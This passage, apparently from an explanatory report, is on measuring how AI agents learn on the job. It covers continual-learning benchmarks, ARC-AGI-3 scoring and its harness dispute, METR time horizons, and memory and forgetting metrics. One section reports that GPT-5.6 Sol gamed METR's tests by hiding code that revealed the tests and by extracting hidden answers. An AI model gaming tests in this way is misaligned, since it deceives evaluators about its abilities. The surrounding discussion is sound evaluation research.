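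A low starting score can also make an agent look like a good learner. In another of the six tasks, the agent estimates how long groups of patients will survive, and a score below zero means that it would have done better by reporting the study's average for every group. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad scored −1.58 over the whole task without experience and −0.78 with it. Of the 12 systems that Asawa and colleagues tested, it had the largest gain but the lowest final score. Even with experience, it did worse than the study's average would have, so a hospital would have no use for it. A milestone should therefore set a minimum for the stateful score as well as for the gain, and testers should publish both scores behind any normalized gain.

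### What the first results showed

The highest overall gain came from the simplest method, in-context learning, which just keeps the whole history in the model's context. With Sonnet 4.6, it achieved a normalized gain of 25.4% on average over the six tasks. The published totals also give a figure for each task:

| Task | Problems | What the agent can discover | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
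| Forecasting a furniture chain's sales | 12 | Growth rates and price effects | 71% |
| Answering questions about a database | 40 | Where facts are and in what units | 25% |
| Monitoring radio channels | 90 | Transmitters that are silent for long periods | 24% |
| Fixing bugs in two codebases | 19 | Where the relevant code and tests are | 23% |
| Estimating patients' survival | 20 | Traits that predict survival across studies | 7% |
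| Playing poker against fixed opponents | 120 | Each opponent's habits | 3% |

The average combines very different results across tasks. Sales forecasting has only 12 of the 301 problems but contributes almost half of the average, because each task counts equally. Without it, the average would be 16%. The survival task is a doubtful test of learning because the agent never finds out how good its estimates were. It can only compare one study with another, which is weak feedback by the benchmark's own standard. Experts judged the task learnable, but no system learned much from it.

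Asawa and colleagues also tested systems that manage memory in more elaborate ways. With the notepad, the model keeps its own notes and sees them at the next step. Mem0 extracts facts automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant ones. ACE maintains a "playbook" that it updates after each problem. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep one long conversation and compress it as it grows. The table gives normalized gains in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals:

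| How the system keeps experience | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 6.2 ± 3.8 |
| Notepad | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 9.4 ± 3.0 |
| Mem0 | not tested | 20.2 ± 5.9 | not tested |
| ACE | not tested | 8.6 ± 2.5 | not tested |
| Claude Code or Codex | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 14.6 (no interval) | not tested |

In tests by Asawa and colleagues, dedicated memory systems brought no reliable improvement over plain in-context learning. The researchers conclude that plain in-context learning outperforms these systems, which is a stronger claim than their results support. Mem0 matched plain context with the same model and at the same cost, about $18 for one run through all six tasks. The notepad did worse than plain context with two models and slightly better with Gemini. ACE performed poorly and cost $63.

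The order at the top is also uncertain. The leader's interval overlaps with those of the next four systems, which include Claude Code and Mem0. The true uncertainty is larger than the intervals suggest, because they don't account for chance variation in the stateless baselines. The researchers repeated the stateful runs five times for every system except Codex but ran each stateless baseline only once. A baseline score that was low by chance would inflate the gain.

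Some forms of memory made performance worse. In the poker task, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over 120 hands when it treated each hand separately. Against the same opponents, it won only 115 with a notepad, but 340 when it kept the whole history.

Newer models may do better, but nobody seems to have published their results. In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed the same 12 systems, although the company's rankings for other benchmarks already included newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. The leaderboard's figures differ somewhat from those in the original paper. Plain context and Claude Code, both with Sonnet 4.6, tie at 24.1%. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 scores 22.4%, plain context 18.9%, and the notepad 15.6%, which is twice the notepad's score in the paper. These differences are another reason not to rely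 on the exact ranking. Snorkel AI also reports that work on a human baseline is under way for some of the tasks. Until it is finished, nobody can say whether 25% is poor or close to what a person would achieve in 12 or 40 attempts.

Memory systems did slightly better in a separate experiment. *SCLATE* (2026), which introduces a platform for training and testing agents that learn, reports that every form of memory beat having none. Adding a special memory system to a harness that already kept its own notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 combinations, eight of them in a harness with especially good notes. In the other 39, the added memory raised the score or left it unchanged, but no single memory system was best for every model.

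None of the 12 systems on the leaderboard updates its weights, so the benchmark cannot yet show whether training would work better than notes. Its sequences are also much shorter than a job. Keeping everything in context is sensible for a few dozen database questions, but six months of office work might fill ten million tokens. The success of plain context here is therefore weak evidence that it could replace other kinds of learning at work.

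### Learning within a phase and across phases

Two systems can have the same gain even though one learns each situation from scratch and the other carries knowledge between situations. Asawa and colleagues separate these abilities using the points where a task enters a new phase, such as when a different poker opponent sits down. On the first problem of a phase, the agent can rely only on its earlier experience, but by the second it also has some feedback from the new phase.

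If f is the share of problems that open a phase, the normalized gain splits into two parts:

stability = f × (average gain on opening problems) / (maximum − stateless)

plasticity = (1 − f) × (average gain on all other problems) / (maximum − stateless)

Stability and plasticity add up to the normalized gain. For example, suppose a task has 40 problems in four phases, with a stateless score of 0.40 and a maximum of 1. An agent gains nothing on the first problem of each phase and 0.20 on each of the other 36. Its stability is 0 and its plasticity is 0.9 × 0.20 / 0.60, or 30%, so everything it learned helped only within a phase.

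ACE, and GPT-5.4 with its whole history in context, showed almost no stability. They improved as they saw more of the same phase and lost those gains when the next one began. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable but adapted less well to new information. Claude Code and most of the plain-context systems adapted quickly.

This measure depends on very few problems. If the periods before and after the database change count as two phases, their opening problems are questions 1 and 21. No agent has any experience at question 1, so the stability figure depends on question 21 alone. The measure also differs from classical measures of forgetting, which retest agents on old tasks. An agent could do well at the start of each new phase and still have forgotten how to handle the first one.

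In one transcript from the sales task, an agent scored 0.945 and decided that it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. After its next score was 0.936, it forecast growth of 16% a year, to 580. Both scores were high, but the agent treated the small difference between them as a reason to abandon its view of long-run demand.

An agent in the survival task made the opposite mistake by ignoring useful experience. It had to estimate survival for 28 groups of patients, defined by traits that did not appear in the current study but did appear in earlier studies the agent had seen. The agent decided that the groups belonged to "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same estimate. It scored 0.005, almost exactly what it would have scored by using the study's average.

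### A head start that fades

On many jobs an agent can keep improving its answer until the deadline, which may give an agent without experience time to catch up with an experienced one. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested this with machine-learning research. They gave five agents sequences of three to five related problems, such as forecasting traffic or finding the formula behind a set of measurements. Each agent normally had 30 minutes per problem to write code, run experiments and submit any number of solutions. In the stateful runs, it kept its conversation, files and results from one problem to the next. In the stateless runs, it began each problem in an empty workspace. The final scores came from hidden test data.

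The experiment measures three gains from experience on a 100-point scale. The initialization gain compares the agents' first valid solutions, and the outcome gain compares their final solutions. The time-convergence gain compares their best scores so far, averaged over the whole time budget and counted as zero until there is a valid solution. Suppose the budget is 30 minutes. An experienced agent finds its first valid solution, worth 80 points, after six minutes, a fresh agent finds an equally good one after 12, and neither improves on it. Their averages are 64 and 48, so the time-convergence gain is 16 points and the other two gains are zero.

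| Agent | Initialization gain | Time-convergence gain | Outcome gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents found good solutions sooner with experience, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better ones. Averaged across the agents, the best score so far was 24.0 points higher with experience after a quarter of the time, 15.7 higher at the halfway mark, 6.5 higher after three quarters and 1.2 higher at the deadline. Without Sonnet, the average difference at the deadline would have been slightly negative.

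Even Sonnet's advantage came mostly from two of the nine kinds of problem. It gained 41 points on the formula-finding problems and 19 on forecasting energy use, almost nine tenths of its total gain. Its average outcome gain on the other seven kinds was 1.2 points.

Much of the early lead came from reaching a first valid solution sooner. Kimi K3 took 9.5 minutes on average to reach one with experience and 18.7 without, so many of its runs without experience presumably still had a score of zero after a quarter of the time. When Qin and colleagues measured time from each run's first valid solution, the time-convergence gain fell to 1.5 points for Kimi and 6.6 for Sonnet, and was close to zero or negative for the other agents. When they also subtracted that solution's score, no agent had an advantage, which suggests that experience helped agents find a first solution sooner, and sometimes a better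 one, but did not make them better at improving it.

A head start can still be valuable to a user, because an agent that finishes in 10 minutes instead of 20 costs less and can do more work in a day. But anyone who claims that experience improves an agent's work has to specify the time limit, because the same pair of runs could show a lead of 24 points at one limit and almost none at another.

Most of these results rest on one stateful and one stateless run per sequence. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison three times only for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its initialization and outcome gains varied by at most 0.75 points, but its time-convergence gain varied by up to 7.1. They consider this variation small compared with the overall effects. It is small compared with the gains for Kimi and Sonnet, which exceed 20 points, but not compared with those for the other three agents, which are between 3.0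 and 7.5. Still, the fact that all five gains were positive is some evidence that experience helps. If experience made no difference and each gain were equally likely to be positive or negative, all five would be positive one time in 32.

### Whether the lessons themselves help

Besides lessons from earlier problems, a stateful agent has working code, knows how to submit a solution and may have a longer prompt than a fresh agent. To isolate the effect of the lessons, Qin and colleagues ran a control on the energy-forecasting sequence with every agent except Kimi. Each problem began in a new session, and the only information carried over from the past was on "insight cards", summaries that agents had written of what they had tried, what worked and when it might fail. Some sessions got cards from earlier problems in the same sequence, some got shuffled cards from unrelated sequences, and some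 got none.

Compared with no cards, the relevant cards raised Sonnet's final score by 14.7 points and GPT-5.4's by 5.0. Shuffled cards raised the scores by nearly the same amounts, 14.9 and 4.8, so these gains are not evidence of successful learning. For Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the relevant cards changed the final score by less than half a point compared with no cards.

The shuffled cards were an imperfect placebo, because at least some came from other forecasting problems, such as weekly health data and daily exchange rates, and general forecasting advice could have helped with energy too. The control also covers only four problems, and an unlucky set of runs without cards would make both kinds of card look good. Still, the control shows that an agent can improve after reading notes without having learned anything specific to its current work.

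Relevant cards did improve the first solutions of three of the four agents, by 2.6 to 5.9 points compared with shuffled cards. In one case, the cards included a suggestion to look for a repeating daily pattern in solar power. The agent noticed that the new data had a different sampling rate and corrected the length of the cycle. Its first solution had less than half the error of the first solution from an agent with shuffled cards.

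In another case, the cards were too specific. Sonnet read that one kind of model had worked best on what looked like the same data, and it submitted that kind of model after nine minutes. With shuffled cards, it took 21 minutes, explored more widely and produced a more accurate forecast.

Agents can also draw too strong a lesson from a real mistake. Opus 5 once ran a long experiment before saving any solution and had nothing to submit at the deadline. It wrote itself a rule to save a valid solution within about three minutes. On the next problem it obeyed the rule, trained on a small part of the data and stopped after two attempts. A fresh copy made eight attempts and got a clearly better result. (Other work on the same computer may have slowed some of these runs, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.)

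### When experience teaches the format

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds its sequences from existing benchmarks, an approach that Asawa and colleagues rejected. It contains 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. A language model judged which tasks might teach skills useful for others, and the researchers used these judgements to order the tasks from easy to hard. The ordering added only a little structure. By one measure, the previous five tasks covered 26% of the skills that the next one needed, compared with 20% in a random order.

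The agents still improved with experience. After each task, they saw the grader's feedback and could write or revise reusable skills. Three models worked through each field's tasks in sequence and also did every task with no memory of the others. The sequential runs scored higher in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and field, by an average of 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. On tasks where both runs produced a valid answer, the sequential runs scored higher in 14 of the 15 combinations, by an average of 0.078.

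Guan and colleagues then tested whether the written skills caused the improvement. In six combinations, they let the agent keep its history and feedback but not write skills. The average score was 0.469 for independent runs, 0.585 with history alone and 0.582 with history and skills. As in Continual Learning Bench, plain context did about as well as the more elaborate system. The skills seemed to help when an answer had to match exactly, while history alone usually did better on open-ended questions. GPT-4o, the weakest of the three models, wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often.

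Some of the improvement may not come from learning law or medicine. On healthcare questions that required an exact match, GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 32% to 86%, whether or not it could write skills. The model is unlikely to have learned that much medicine from a few dozen questions, and may instead have learned the required answer format from the feedback. Guan and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. A simple test would be to tell the independent agent the required format in advance and measure how much of the gain remains.

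Learning a format is still learning, and office workers have to do it too, but calling the result medical expertise gained on the job would be misleading.

### Adding a fresh copy to the invoice trial

The invoice trial can use the same methods. After the six weeks, the tester gives the same 200 new invoices to the experienced agent and to a fresh copy, with the same time limit. Both should know how to enter their answers, so that the experienced agent gets no credit for learning to use the form.

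If the fresh copy gets 60% right and the experienced agent 90%, the normalized gain is 75%. The leading system in Continual Learning Bench achieved 71% on its best task and 25% on average. The trial sets a high standard, although it allows far more practice than any task in that benchmark.

With 200 invoices, chance alone would make a gain of 30 percentage points uncertain by about eight points in either direction, even if mistakes were independent. A gain from 80% to 85% would be uncertain by about seven points, so the tester could not distinguish it from zero. The tester should therefore repeat the whole six weeks with several new copies of the agent, and run the fresh baseline just as often.

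To show what kind of learning took place, a third agent would process the same 200 invoices, starting with notes that another copy made at a different firm. If it gets 85% right, most of the improvement came from learning accounts-payable work in general, and a vendor could ship those notes with the product. If it gets 62% right, the experienced agent learned how this firm works.

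## Measuring how fast an agent learns compared with a person

The invoice trial can show that experience raised an agent's score from 60% to 90%, but not whether 600 invoices was a lot for that improvement. A new clerk might have needed only 100. To call an agent a fast or slow learner, a tester needs a measure of learning speed and people to compare the agent with.

### Skill and the speed of acquiring it

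François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills is a starting point for such a measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he relates this efficiency to three other quantities. Priors are what a system knows or assumes before it meets the task. Experience is what it then gets to see and try. Generalization difficulty is how far the test differs from anything the priors and experience have prepared the system for. Without the technical detail, the idea is roughly:

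efficiency = (skill reached × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Suppose one agent trains on 50,000 of a firm's old invoices and then processes 95% of new ones correctly, while a similar agent trains on 40 and processes 90% correctly. The first agent is more skilled, but the second learned far more efficiently, so a high score alone doesn't measure learning efficiency. Chollet points out that developers can build a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks yet barely generalizes, if they can give it unlimited priors or experience.

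His full version uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. Nobody can compute those lengths for a real agent, so practical tests try to keep priors and experience comparable instead. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to learning efficiency. The doubt may be justified, but employers have reason to care about learning speed either way.

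### What a player has to find out

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which in March 2026 released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games meant to put his definition into practice. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial.

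Players know which inputs are available and that they should try to win. They have to discover what each key does, which object they control, how the other objects behave and what counts as winning. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so a player who got through level 2 by luck will probably get stuck soon after.

The foundation tries to control each of Chollet's quantities. To limit priors, it uses games that rely only on basic ideas such as persistent objects, symmetry and gravity, and contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols. It measures experience by the number of actions taken. To make generalization difficult, it keeps 110 of the games private. These mostly work differently from the 25 public ones, so practicing on the public games should help little.

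### Scoring one level

The foundation had about ten members of the public play each game, with one attempt each. For every level, it ranks the people who finished by their number of actions and takes the middle one as the human baseline. Suppose five people finish level 3 in 18, 22, 30, 41 and 65 actions. The baseline is 30. An agent that needs 40 actions scores:

(30 / 40)² = 56%

The score squares the ratio of baseline actions to the agent's actions, so an agent that needs 60 actions, twice the baseline, scores only 25%. Thinking doesn't count as an action, but restarting a level does, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains. To save money, the foundation stops an agent at five times the baseline, here 150 actions, so any level it finishes scores at least 4%.

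Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, level 1 has a weight of 1 and level 6 a weight of 6, for a total of 21. If the agent matches the baseline on the first two levels, scores 56% on the third and never finishes the fourth, its score for the game is:

(1 × 100% + 2 × 100% + 3 × 56%) / 21 = 22%

The overall score is the average over all games. An agent that beats the baseline on a level can score up to 115% for it, which can make up for a slow level in the same game but not an unfinished one. (The paper's equation would allow 132%, but its text and ARC Prize's documentation both give 115%.) ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* therefore wrongly claims that a score of 100% means an AI matched the baseline on every level.

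The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two testers finished each game. On the public games, testers finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and 12 of 14 people failed to finish one of the games. The baseline for each level leaves out everyone who failed to finish it, so an agent that scores 100% has matched typical successful players. That is much better than a typical player, whose score OpenAI estimates at 48% on the public games.

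Action counts also mix learning a game with playing it. Suppose a person finishes one level in 20 actions and another in 100, spending ten actions on each to find out the rules. An agent that spends 20 actions finding out the rules each time, and otherwise plays the same way, learns at half the person's speed on both levels but scores 44% on the short one and 83% on the long one. The foundation estimates the fewest actions each game requires from someone who already knows the rules. A tester could use this estimate to separate learning from playing, but the score does not include it.

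### The dispute over the harness

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at release, with 0.50%. That score uses the rules of April 2026, when the foundation changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median player and raised the limit for a level from 100% to 115%. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, and OpenAI attributed the low score to the harness. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises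 older material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in this result, and the foundation doesn't rank models on public games because developers may have prepared for them.

ARC Prize replied that it uses the same approach for every model to keep comparisons fair, as The Decoder reported. In September, however, it tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on 55 private games. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports these scores:

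| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. The news site TNW points out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with the maximum. TNW also criticises a widespread comparison, which it had made itself, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

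The 62.7% figure is the right one for ranking Astra against other models under shared conditions. Those conditions are not entirely neutral, because the harness deletes a model's earlier reasoning, which reduces performance more for models trained to rely on it. The 99.9% figure reflects what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI built for it. It is also better for comparing Astra with people, because people remember what they were thinking one move ago.

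With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. It now finds that the best models usually play about as efficiently as people once they work out a game's rules.

Other companies have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all from November 2026. Smaller models remain far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 96.5% on the first ARC test, which uses static puzzles, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark can still identify weak learners, but it no longer separates the best ones. A quoted score should also name the harness, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses to distinguish two kinds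 of result.

These results are good evidence that the best agents can learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar game in as few actions as a successful human player. They are weaker evidence of efficiency in Chollet's sense, because the action count leaves out what a model learned in training. The foundation warned that developers could generate millions of similar games and train on them. It believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. Outsiders cannot check how much training on similar games Astra had.

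The agents' learning is also expensive. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, whereas the human testers received about $13 a game before bonuses. Agents also don't have to retain what they learn after a game ends, so a fixed agent, which forgets everything between sessions, could score 100%.

### Task length is a different quantity

METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, not how fast the model works or learns. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. From the model's success rates, METR estimates the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. A horizon of 11 hours therefore does not mean that the agent worked for 11 hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6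 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) makes the same distinction.

An agent could have a time horizon of several weeks and still need the same correction every morning. Horizons have grown because developers released better models. This growth shows that training has improved, but not whether any of these models learns from its work.

The human times also need careful interpretation, because they come mostly from skilled people who are new to the code and lack the context an employee on the project would have. Suppose a repair takes a newcomer six hours, including four spent understanding the code, and takes the usual programmer two. A model that makes the repair gets credit for a six-hour task but saves the firm only two hours of its own programmer's time. The four-hour difference comes from what that programmer has already learned on the job, so a long horizon doesn't show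 that an agent can match an experienced employee.

The measurement itself broke down with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates:

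| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide. For comparison, METR had earlier put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes.

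A milestone should count cheating as failure, because an employer could not use work that passes the test without completing the task. But this rule can underestimate a model that cheated on a task it could have done honestly. An author who uses time horizons should state the rule before the test and publish the share of attempts it affects.

### How people learn a job

People's successful attempts at the games last a median of 8.1 minutes, but learning a job takes months. Economists have measured how workers improve in a few jobs where output is easy to count. Kathryn Shaw and Edward Lazear studied workers who replace car windscreens and found that their output rose steeply over about the first eight months. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support staff and found that those with two months' experience and an AI assistant did as well as those with more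 than six months' experience and no assistant.

Neither result gives a standard for an invoice clerk. But the second shows that testers have to specify what help the human workers get, because "as fast as a new employee" could mean two months or six in the same job, depending on that help.

The tester should therefore measure people in the job that the agent is supposed to learn. For the invoice trial, ten clerks who have worked elsewhere but never for this firm would be a reasonable group. They should get the same written instructions as the agent, the same invoices in the same order, the same corrections and the same ten hours of a manager's time. Both the clerks and the agent should be free to keep notes. The results should include clerks who gave up, because leaving them out would make people seem to learn faster than they do.

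Equal working hours are harder to arrange. A clerk who checks 12 invoices an hour needs 50 hours for 600 invoices, while an agent might finish them in two hours. If both worked for 50 hours, the agent could practise on thousands more invoices, and if both stopped after two, the clerk would have seen only 24. The fairest solution is to give both the same number of invoices and the same amount of the manager's time, and to report their working hours separately. The agent's speed may help it less than expected, because it still has to wait for the manager's corrections.

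Published comparisons between people and AI often differ on one of these points:

- In *Game2Player* (2026), people play video games in real time while the models can pause after every step.
- *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study of people playing ARC-AGI-3, excluded anyone who could not finish a practice game in ten minutes and analysed only completed games.
- *DiG-bench* (2026) gives people and agents the same information and counts only people's first attempts, but many of its players were puzzle enthusiasts.

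People and AI received the same information in ARC-AGI-3, as ARC Prize states, but people saw the grid as a coloured picture and the models received it as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception affects performance on these games more than planning does. ARC Prize disagrees because a harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0% to 97.1% with the same text format. This shows that a model can score well with text input, but the harness also let the model process the grids with its own code, which may have solved the perception problem.

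Testers cannot give a language model and a human clerk the same priors. The model has read more about accounting than any clerk, while the clerk has a lifetime of experience dealing with managers. A fair trial can therefore show which of them becomes useful with less experience at this firm, but not which is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

### When the agent starts ahead and the person overtakes it

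Suppose that such a trial produces the following curves, where n is the number of invoices on which the learner has received feedback and e is about 2.718:

agent's accuracy = 86 − 26 × e^(−n/100)

person's accuracy = 95 − 55 × e^(−n/200)

The agent starts at 60% and levels off near 86%. The person starts at 40%, improves more slowly at first relative to their own limit, and approaches 95%.

| Invoices with feedback | Agent | Person |
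|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 100 | 76% | 62% |
| 200 | 82% | 75% |
| 300 | 85% | 83% |
| 400 | 86% | 88% |
| 600 | 86% | 92% |

The person overtakes the agent after about 344 invoices. Whether the agent "learns faster" depends on how the tester summarises the curves:

| Summary | Agent | Person | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices needed to reach 80% | 147 | 260 | Agent |
| Invoices needed to reach 90% | Never reaches it | 480 | Person |
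| Average accuracy over 600 invoices | 82% | 78% | Agent |
| Accuracy after 600 invoices | 86% | 92% | Person |

The number of cases needed to reach a threshold is the most useful summary for a manager who wants to know when to stop checking the work. It depends heavily on the threshold, as the first two rows show, so the author should base the threshold on what the job requires. The sample criterion for accounts-payable work requires 90%, and this agent would fail it however long the trial lasted.

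Average accuracy is the area under the learning curve divided by the number of invoices. It measures how much correct work the firm gets during the learning period, which is about 490 correct invoices from the agent and 465 from the person. This is the right summary for a job that lasts only a few weeks. In a longer trial, the person's average overtakes the agent's after about 920 invoices.

The final level matters most for a permanent job, but it doesn't measure learning speed. A learner that needed 590 invoices to reach 92% would get the same result as one that needed 50.

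A high starting score improves the results in the first three rows of the table even if the agent learns nothing. An agent that began at 81% and stayed there would reach the 80% threshold immediately. The tester therefore also needs to measure the gain over a fresh copy of the agent. For the same reason, it is better to publish the whole curve than any one summary.

Real curves are also much less smooth. If the tester checked progress on blocks of 50 invoices, an agent whose true accuracy was 86% would still reach 90%, or 45 correct, in about 28% of blocks, assuming independent mistakes. Over eight blocks, the chance of at least one such false pass is more than nine in ten. With 200 invoices per check, the chance of a false pass on any one check falls to about 6%. The tester should use 200 invoices per check and count the threshold as reached only when the agent passes two checks in a row.

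## Testing whether learning lasts and can be corrected

An agent that passes two checks of 200 invoices in a row has reached the threshold, but it may not stay there. A month later it could have lost the rule about net prices, or it could still be following that rule after the firm has dropped it. Testers often report a single score for "memory", although it can go wrong in four separate ways. In the invoice example, the agent should:

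- recall the rule, by answering "net" when the manager asks how the firm quotes prices;
- use the rule, by drafting a correct invoice when nobody has mentioned prices;
- keep its old abilities, such as writing a payment reminder as well as it did before;
- drop the rule once it is false, by adding tax when the firm starts quoting prices with tax.

An agent that searches its notes only when asked a question will recall the rule but still print the wrong prices. A fixed agent keeps nothing, so it can't damage its old abilities or follow an outdated rule. Good results on the last two tests therefore mean little unless the agent has also learned something.

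### Measuring what later learning does to earlier learning

The usual way to detect lost abilities is to retest every task after the agent learns each new one. The scores form an accuracy matrix, from which *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) derives three summary measures. Suppose an agent learns three office tasks in order:

| Tested after learning | Invoices | Expense claims | Payment reminders |
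|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Invoices | **0.90** | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Expense claims | 0.70 | **0.80** | 0.46 |
| Payment reminders | 0.60 | 0.75 | **0.85** |

The bold figures are the scores when the agent had just learned each task. Average final accuracy is the mean of the bottom row:

(0.60 + 0.75 + 0.85) / 3 = 0.73

Backward transfer is the average change in the earlier tasks between first learning and the end. It leaves out the last task because nothing came after it:

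((0.60 − 0.90) + (0.75 − 0.80)) / 2 = −0.175

Forward transfer shows whether earlier tasks helped before the agent practised a new one. It compares the score just before learning each task with the score of an agent that has learned nothing:

((0.42 − 0.30) + (0.46 − 0.40)) / 2 = 0.09

Backward transfer can also be positive, when learning later tasks improves performance on earlier ones. The 2017 paper reports this for its own method on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs that a network learned to recognise in 20 stages.

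The agent lost a third of its score on invoices and almost nothing on expense claims, but its backward transfer (−0.175) and final accuracy would be the same if it had lost 0.175 on each. An agent that learned nothing would have a backward transfer of zero. It is therefore best to publish the whole matrix, which here also shows that most of the loss on invoices happened while the agent was learning expense claims.

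The matrix covers only the tasks in the sequence, so the tester still needs a fixed set of general tasks, as in the sample criterion. An agent that learns from all its work will also learn from the retests. To prevent this, the tester can save a copy of the agent, including its notes, at each stage and test only the copy.

Negative backward transfer can occur even when an agent's weights are frozen. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a coding agent might write itself a repair rule after fixing errors at list boundaries. A shared memory might then insert that rule into the agent's instructions for sorting problems, where it does harm. The proposed remedy is to control which tasks can retrieve each rule. This loss is easier to undo than catastrophic forgetting in the weights, because someone can delete the rule.

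### Why good recall need not improve work

The first benchmarks for agents' memory tested recall. LoCoMo (Maharana et al., 2024) is still widely used. *Hippocampus* (2026) reports that two language models with invented personalities and life events generated LoCoMo's long conversations, which people then edited for consistency. *AMA* (2026) counts ten conversations of about 27 sessions each and 1,540 questions, 841 of which require finding only one piece of information. Each conversation has about 16,600 tokens. A context window of one million tokens could hold 60 of them, so a current model can reread the whole conversation before it answers.

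LongMemEval uses longer histories, about 115,000 tokens per question in its standard version. According to *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), it tests whether a system can find information, combine it across sessions, reason about time, handle updated facts, and decline to answer when the history does not contain the answer.

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) moves from facts about a user to knowledge of a workplace. Its 451 questions about specialised web environments cover what is on the pages, how it changes, how to carry out procedures, which traps keep recurring, and whether a question rests on a false premise. A memory system reads records of an agent's past work and selects a short body of evidence, which is used to answer the question. This is much closer to what an experienced colleague knows, but an agent that can describe a procedure perfectly may still make mistakes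 when carrying it out.

One reason for the gap is that the agent can tell from a question what to look for. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) criticises LoCoMo and LongMemEval for supplying the query, so that the agent only has to retrieve and answer. At work, the agent has to realise for itself that an old correction applies. A new order from a client may not contain the words "net" or "tax", so a search based on its text could miss the note.

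A longer history also affects recall and use differently. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) compared three kinds of memory on 100 cases each as the conversation grew longer. Recall of single facts held up and recall of events spread over time declined steadily, but the ability to respect constraints only implied earlier in the conversation collapsed. For example, if a manager mentions that cash is tight this month, a good assistant would stop suggesting that the firm pay suppliers early.

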